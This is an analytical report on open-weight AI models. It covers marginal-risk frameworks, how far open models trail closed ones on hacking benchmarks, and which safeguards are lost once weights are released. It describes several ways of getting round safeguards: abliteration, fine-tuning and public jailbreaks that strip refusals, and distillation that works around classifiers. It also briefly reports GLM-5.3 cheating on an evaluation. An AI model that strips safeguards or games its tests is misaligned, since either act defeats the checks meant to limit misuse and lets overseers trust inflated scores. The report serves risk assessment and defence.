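# Open-weight AI models and the limits of defences designed for closed models

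## What open-weight models are and why they change the threat

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, while most models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are open-weight. Many protections against dangerous use are part of the service, so they do not apply to someone running a downloaded copy.

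### Weights, and two ways of using them

Training starts with more or less random numbers, called weights, and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Everything the model learns, from grammar to virology, is stored in the weights. To answer a request, a fairly short program converts the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer by layer to produce the next word or part of a word, and repeats. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can therefore run the model without anything more from the developer.

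When someone uses a closed model, through a website or an API (a channel by which one program calls another), each request goes to the company's computers. The company can screen the request with a classifier (a separate program that looks for dangerous content), record it under the customer's account, block the answer, or close the account. An open-weight model can be downloaded as a set of files, usually from the public repository Hugging Face, and no request then has to go back to the developer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where the copy may run: the user's own hardware, a general cloud service, or a company that specialises in hosting models. The developer sees none of this use by default, though a specialised host at least knows which model it is running and could agree to watch for abuse.

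Many developers of open-weight models also sell hosted access to them, and the two versions have different protections. The French company Mistral warned users that the safeguards on its API do not carry over to self-hosted copies of Mistral Large 4, according to the Russian site iXBT (*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, 2026).

A model that is free to download may still be too large to run at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, which is still far too much for a single consumer graphics card, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Private buyers can get hardware that runs smaller models. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each,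 according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026).

### Why "open-weight" and not "open source"

News reports often use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably. In software, open source means that anyone can read, alter and redistribute a program's source code. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and training code, which developers rarely publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. But a Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code for its national model.

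Someone who has only a model's weights can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. This is a real loss for scientists but matters much less to attackers, who only want a working model.

Open-weight models can come with licence restrictions, but a criminal can ignore terms that a large company has reason to respect. Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, modify and pass on Kimi K3.1 Pro, but requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to the model and bills more than 20 million dollars a year (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite the allegation that Chinese military projects used Meta's models, even though Meta's licence ruled out military use.

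### What release changes

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open models apart: broader access, more room for customisation, the ability to run the model locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw it or to monitor its use. For safety, this means that anyone can modify the model and nobody can monitor its use or undo its release.

Many people want a model's weights so that they can modify it. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small set of data, can teach a model a neglected language or the vocabulary of a hospital. It can also remove the model's refusals, because the refusals also came from training. A quicker method, called abliteration, edits the weights directly so that the model stops declining requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models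 under the search term "abliterated". Many of those are presumably variants of the same few originals, so the figure is better evidence of how common the practice has become than of how many different models it has been used on. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a service, which can also weaken the safeguards, but the company can inspect the training data and switch the service off.

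The same CBS News article reports that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, found through monitoring that people were using its models in ways that could have helped develop biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot could do none of this for a copy of Kimi on a private server, because it would not know the copy existed.

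A company that finds a fault in a closed model can correct it for every user at once or take the model offline. A developer of open weights can remove the files from its own page and offer a safer successor in the hope that people switch. Both steps help to slow the spread of a harmful model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but neither reaches the copies that people already hold. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot reverse that release.

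### The threat model

Security engineers plan with a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what means, and against which defences. For example, a fraudster might want a language model to write convincing emails to a company's accounts department. With a closed model, he has to get past the model's refusals, the monitoring of his account, and the company's mail filter. If he instead downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals, he only has to get past the mail filter.

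| Entry in the threat model | Closed model behind a service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can attack | Customers whom the company has not blocked | Anyone who can obtain a copy |
| What they can do to the model | Write prompts, and sometimes fine-tune under the company's rules | Write prompts, fine-tune, edit the weights, switch off any filter |
| What the developer sees | Requests, answers and accounts | Nothing by default |
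| What the developer can do after an abuse | Block the user, correct the model, withdraw it | Stop further downloads from its own page, publish a replacement |
| Which capability to plan for | That of the system as the company runs it | The most that a skilled team could draw out of the weights |
| Defences in the wider world, such as mail filters and software patches | In place | In place |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential attackers into four groups: ordinary users, who rely on published tricks and ready-made tools; skilled developers with a single powerful machine; professional teams that can retrain a model in full; and well-resourced actors whose money, data and computing power match those of a developer. A closed service can exclude some of these people, but an open release is available to all of them. The groups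 also help one another, since a professional team needs to remove a model's safeguards only once and can then post the result for ordinary users to download. The size of the largest models therefore offers less protection than it might seem to, though it still offers some, because a stripped copy of a 2.8-trillion-weight model is as expensive to run as the original.

Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that the threshold for dangerous capability should be lower for an open model than for a closed one. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself, so Z.ai has endorsed a stricter standard for its own products. Developers decide how much stricter the standard should be.

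In joint guidance for businesses, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA argue that openness alone does not determine a system's risk, which depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Help Net Security reports on the guidance in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The argument is right for the businesses it addresses. A bank that runs an open model can add its own filters, access controls and logs, and may end up with a safer system than a careless customer of a closed model. The argument does not apply to misuse, because the attacker then decides whether to restore the safeguards.

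### Marginal risk

None of this settles how much harm a particular release would do. Fraudsters wrote emails before language models existed, and a good deal of dangerous biology is in libraries. The standard test is therefore marginal risk: the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. The idea appeared first in a policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the 2024 proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises. Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors then turned it into a procedure with six steps:

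1. Name the threat: the kind of misuse, how it would work, and who would attempt it with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is already, without open models.
3. Establish which defences exist already, both technical and legal.
4. Produce evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition, since defences also change.
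6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They said this made the studies insufficient on their own to show an added risk, but not wrong. In two trial analyses of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had made such pictures easy for non-experts to produce, the harm was documented, and there was no practical way to recall the models.

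The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and it rested on the explicit assumption that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. We therefore can't assume it holds for the models of late 2026. The same procedure can still be applied to them, and Kapoor and colleagues expected people to repeat it as capabilities grew.

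How much risk an open model adds depends on the baseline. Suppose a closed model can already help with a dangerous task but its safeguards usually prevent it. An equally capable open model adds no risk compared with what the closed model can do, but it does add risk compared with what an attacker can get from the closed model in practice, because it provides the help that the safeguards were blocking. Kapoor and colleagues allow for the second comparison, provided that someone tests how well the safeguards work instead of assuming that closed models are safe.

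The test can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. If each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a series of small, individually acceptable steps can add up to a large increase that nobody assessed as a whole. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend as well as the single model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet.

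### Who publishes open weights in late 2026, and who gains

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), twelve days after it began selling hosted access. Other open-weight models include Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and the phone maker Xiaomi also publishes weights. Alibaba has long released open models in its Qwen series, but Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November, is closed, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

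Outside China, Mistral released the weights of the finished trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 around the end of October. On 15 October, Meta announced its return to large open releases in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with the 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo. One of its vice presidents said in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) that the company had seen a gap in the market for an American open-weight model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their best models closed but also offer open-weight ones. Mozilla puts the best open models roughly four months behind the closed ones.

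Open-weight models can give users privacy, offline access and lower prices. A hospital or a bank can run a model on its own premises, so that no patient record or account detail leaves the building. In an example from Mozilla, farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal. Moonshot charges 2 dollars per million tokens (pieces of words) of input to Kimi K3.1 Pro and 10 dollars per million of output, a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their newest flagships, though the saving is smaller if a model needs more tokens for the same job. Those who run the model themselves pay for machines and skilled staff instead, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* cautions that both can be expensive at scale.

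Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, which an API does not show. They also need the model to stay available, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer retires it. Open weights also make users less dependent on a handful of suppliers. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the iXBT report on Mistral links that restriction to the growing demand for European models outside American export controls. Open weights do less to reduce dependence on chip suppliers, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, since everyone still buys chips from the same few makers.

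Much of the industry supports these arguments. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) urged American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. It started with 25 companies, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by early August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed during the first weekend and that Anthropic did not. The signatories concede that open models carry distinct risks but argue that the models also help people find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. NVIDIA and Microsoft supply the chips and cloud services on which open models run, and Anthropic's business is closed models.

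The essayist Andrew Dickson belongs to neither camp. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, from February 2026, he argues that prominent forecasts, including Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", leave out open models and therefore rely on defences that fail once an attacker has the weights. He does not call for regulating open models today, because he regards open-source software as one of humanity's most valuable public goods. He wants people to use the remaining time to look for alternatives to regulation, if any exist.

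## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The time left for the search Dickson proposes depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Researchers measure this lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates for 2026 are between four and seven months. They differ partly because open-weight models are further behind in some skills than in others, and partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

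### How to calculate a lag

The basic method for measuring the gap is to give an open model and a series of closed models the same test. Researchers then find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as the open one and count the time between the two release dates.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. Closed models had therefore passed Kimi's level by 18 November, which gives a lag of five months. Counting instead from the release of GPT-5, whose score is slightly closer to Kimi's, gives a lag of more than eight months.

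The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released by OpenAI seven months apart.

Release dates cause smaller problems. Some developers sell hosted access before they publish the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and only the date the weights are published matters to someone who wants to remove the safeguards. Companies also use closed models internally before they sell them, so the capability may be older than the launch.

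### Epoch's general estimates

Epoch's own estimate, which allows for uncertainty in the scores, is that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. To judge this, it repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index from each one. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples, a test that a model can pass even when its central score is lower. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

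A daily average includes the periods between open releases, when the lag grows by one day every day. Comparing two release dates measures the lag only when the open model is released, so it tends to give a smaller number.

Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The difference in scores grew from about 7 points to 8, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the confidence interval for the newer figure is 7 to 11 points, which includes the old one, so the increase is weak evidence for former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction that open models would fall further behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the opposite trend in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Using outside data on models released up to October 2025, it found that the gap had narrowed over two years to four to eight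 months.

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their most capable models, which then never enter the index. In *Import AI 465*, Clark wrote that the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed brittle, and he suspected it had been tuned to the benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but Epoch has no such stake and describes the same tendency.

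A general index also averages over skills that develop at different speeds. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November 2025. CAISI found that it solved 93.1 per cent of the problems on one mathematics test, slightly more than the 91.8 per cent solved by GPT-5, which was released three months earlier. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it solved 40.0 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5 and 46.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was therefore at most three months behind closed models in mathematics and at least five months behind in hacking.

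### AISI's study of hacking skills

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI directly measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. It covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which were both candidates for the leading open model when they came out.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a specific skill such as attacking a website, working out what a compiled program does, or breaking a cipher. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need:

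- 18 tasks for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years of experience
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
- 8 for an expert with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable models of four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Only eight tasks are at expert level, so the comparison is least informative about the hardest tasks.

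In the second part, the models attacked "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out the attack from there on its own. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

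GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI concluded from these results that recent open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it had tested internally from January to September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 well but is too low for V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated network must have been more than seven months.

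AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens on the range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

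A user could run V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. Repeated runs help with tasks the model sometimes solves, but not with a step it can never complete. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has fewer ranges. When a model stalls, the researchers also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they show what a model can do to a poorly protected network. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes their scores slightly too low. It also warns against using the result to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview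 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, again a lag of four months. The open model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. So open models are not always furthest behind in hacking. Much less is public about the lag in biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

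### Kimi K3 and the choice of threshold

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a lag depends on the level of performance that counts as a match.

One of the tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a working means of attack, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. Early stages include reproducing a crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target and so take it over.

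| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is the source for the American models' ExploitBench score and for GLM-5.2's failure to reach code execution. The other figures come from the institutes' page.

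K3 also completed the whole of "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, was the first model to do so, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives its success rate as six in ten. The lag was therefore about three months if the threshold is a single completed attack. K3 had not reached the higher threshold of success in at least half of all attempts, so that lag was still growing when the institutes published their assessment. The same was true of code execution on ExploitBench.

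The right threshold depends on whether the attacker can retry unnoticed. An attacker who can does not need a reliable model, because ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-ten chance, would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. On a network with working alarms, the first failure might alert the defenders. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

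UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure what those models can do at most. The comparison therefore measures how far K3 trails the closed models' full capability, and those models' scores overstate the help an ordinary customer gets.

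### Tests of GLM-5.3

K3 did not lead the open models for long. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic published a comparison with its own models on 29 September. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as strong at building complete exploits without human help.

Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. These results put GLM-5.3 ahead of the closed models from February and close to one from April, a lag of about four months. They can't be compared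 directly with the joint assessment of K3, because Anthropic counted attempts while the two institutes counted flaws.

Epoch estimated a longer lag for the same model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. Barry used a hacking-specific version of Epoch AI's index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. A combined score is less sensitive to one unusually good result, so Barry's figure is the better guide to GLM-5.3's general level. Anthropic's result still matters to anyone defending a browser, since an attacker needs only the one skill in which the model does best. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to emphasise how capable and how poorly protected a rival's free model is, but CAISI's own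 assessment, published on 17 September, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Two more tests followed on 30 October. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser, which shows that its skills extend beyond benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the security company Irregular recorded successful multistage attacks by the model but also caught it cheating. If a tester misses cheating, the model's score is too high and its lag behind closed models appears too short.

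All of these tests concern GLM-5.3. Moonshot, Meta and Amazon have since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, Muse Spark Open and Ergo, and any of them may have changed the lag.

### What a lag means in capability

A lag in months does not show how much more the closed models can do. One way to convert it uses the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the leading models' time horizon for cyber tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as Help Net Security reported. If open models follow the same curve with a delay, then

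ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

A lag of 4 months gives a ratio of 2^(4 ÷ 4.7), or about 1.8, and a lag of 7 months gives 2^(7 ÷ 4.7), or about 2.8. So when an open model can handle tasks that take an expert one hour, the best closed models can handle tasks that take roughly 1.8 to 2.8 hours. This illustration assumes steady growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the trend predicted, so the ratio may have been larger since April.

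The security research firm Lyptus Research measured both the lag of open models and the growth in time horizons on the same 291 tasks, with ten professional security experts taking part. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, and time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about twice as long as open models could.

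A shorter lag need not mean a smaller difference in ability. If the lag halves while progress becomes twice as fast, the ratio of time horizons stays the same. In November 2025 AISI still believed that time horizons were doubling every eight months. At that rate, the lag of 6 to 10 months that it measured in 2025 corresponded to a ratio of about 1.7 to 2.4, close to the ratio for 2026. AISI's later estimate implies that progress in 2025 was faster than it had thought, which would mean that the difference in ability has shrunk. Defenders mostly need to know the lag in months, because it determines how long they have to prepare.

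A model's token limit can matter as much as the choice of model. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a larger increase than the difference between open and closed models in the same study. The Codex result does not establish that open models gain as much from extra tokens. If they do, an attacker could make up for an older model by running it longer, and AISI's prices suggest that this would often be affordable.

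### What shortens the lag, and what lengthens it

Developers of open-weight models can catch up faster by training on the outputs of stronger models, a method called distillation. A developer sends many requests to the stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model can then learn ways of solving problems without repeating the long trial and error that produced them. Some developers distil their own large models into smaller ones without controversy. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

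Anthropic made allegations of this kind in February 2026. The Decoder reported that after the launch of Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's model Fable. The Decoder suggests this would explain why K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly at building exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. A model trained on those answers would pick up the general skills but miss the dangerous ones.

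The explanation is plausible, but K3's scores are weak evidence for the accusation. Kimi K2 Thinking showed the same imbalance between mathematics and hacking in November 2025, and a developer that concentrated on popular benchmarks would produce it too. Even if the explanation is right for K3, blocking hacking requests may delay open models only briefly, because they can acquire the skill in other ways.

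Z.ai, for example, said that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is everything that follows the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Software is well suited to this because a computer can test whether code works. Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and improved it in about two months. GLM-5.2 had not reached arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, whereas GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in about one attempt in eight. Z.ai called these hacking skills "emergent" in its announcement, which suggests that they came from training in programming more generally. Z.ai did not have to pay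 for a new base model, though its account does not establish what the extra training cost.

Published research also helps. Clark noted that Moonshot planned to release a research paper with K3's weights. Other developers can copy methods from such papers or start from the weights themselves.

Estimates suggest that matching a leading model can take far less computing power than training the leading model did. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5.0 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many. The two models have almost the same score on Epoch's index, 148.2 and 147.4. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and took an estimated eleven times as much computation as Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels both closed models' computation figures speculative, and xAI may have used its computers less efficiently than others, but errors in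 the estimates alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

A shortage of computing power still holds open developers back. Besides the final training run, a developer needs computing power for the experiments that precede it and for the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires. American export controls also restrict Chinese developers' access to the best chips. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had nevertheless used NVIDIA's GB300, a restricted chip. If he is right, K3 is weak evidence of what developers can achieve under effective controls.

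Secrecy also lengthens the lag, because closed developers no longer publish most of their methods and competitors can't distil a model they can't query. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues credit this with giving those defenders a head start. GLM-5.3 still arrived about four months later. Restricted releases make the lag harder to measure, because a model that outsiders can't test extends the closed developers' lead without appearing in Epoch's index.

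## Which safeguards are lost when weights are released

Anthropic could limit access to Mythos Preview to selected defenders because nobody else had the weights. Most of the other protections around a closed model also depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. The table lists seven of them and what remains of each when someone else runs a downloaded copy.

| Protection | What it does | What it depends on | What remains on a stranger's machine |
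|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Weights that nobody has altered | The refusals, until someone removes them |
| Classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers | Every request passing through the company's computers | Nothing, unless the user installs one |
| Account monitoring | Reveals patterns across many requests | Records of what each customer asks | Nothing |
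| Identity checks and restricted access | Keep the riskiest abilities for approved users | Control over who can reach the model | A delay, if the developer holds the weights back at first |
| Bans | Cut off a user after an abuse | An account to close | Nothing |
| Updates | Correct a flaw for every user | Control of every running copy | A safer version that nobody has to install |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model away from everyone | Control of every running copy | Fewer new downloads |

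### Refusal training

Refusal training is the only protection in the table that is part of the model, so every downloaded copy starts with it. It mainly changes whether the model answers a request, and most of the knowledge stays in the weights. Someone who can edit the weights can therefore remove the refusals and keep the knowledge.

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested how easily safeguards can be removed from open-weight models. The newspaper used software from a public code repository to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack and wrote code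 for stealing credit card details.

The test showed that the refusals are easy to remove, but not that the answers were correct or useful. Both models are also far weaker than the leading open models of late 2026. The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and many of the people who downloaded the altered models presumably just want a model that refuses fewer harmless requests.

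Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it evaluates its models before launch. A developer may decide from such tests not to publish a dangerous model, but the tests do not make the refusals harder to remove.

Refusals can also weaken unintentionally. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can damage its protections while its performance stays the same. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could end up with weaker refusals than the developer tested, and an ordinary performance test would not reveal the change.

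### How much GLM-5.2 refused to begin with

Some open-weight models refuse few requests even before anyone alters them. SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology, meaning research with both peaceful and harmful applications. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it.

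A developer decides how much refusal training its model gets whether or not it releases the weights, so the release does not by itself explain why GLM-5.2 refused so little. The Next Web notes that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model.

The American government's testers got a more mixed result in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). They ran the downloaded weights on their own servers, so they were testing only the model's refusal training. They first gave it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, then repeated the requests using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

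By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ran to as many as 300 turns and did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the study.

GLM-5.2 probably produced both sets of results because it reacts more to a stated bad purpose than to a dangerous task. That would stop a careless amateur, but a competent attacker can leave the purpose out. CAISI's comparison with the American models also combines two kinds of protection, because those models had their classifiers switched on and GLM-5.2 had none. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, since it tested only prompts and left the refusal training intact.

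### Classifiers, restricted access and updates

A classifier is a separate program, so whoever runs the model decides whether to run the classifier too. Some developers publish one, such as Mistral, which released an open-weight classifier called Shieldstral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. The UK AI Security Institute points out that users can easily disable such filters. It still recommends them as protection against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a component businesses can build into their products.

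Classifiers on a closed model can frustrate even a well-resourced team, if an allegation in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is accurate. Anthropic says that before the release of GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to use Claude Fable as a source of training material on hacking, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Z.ai's staff then got what they wanted from the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. A capable open-weight model without safeguards gives anyone blocked by a closed service another place to go.

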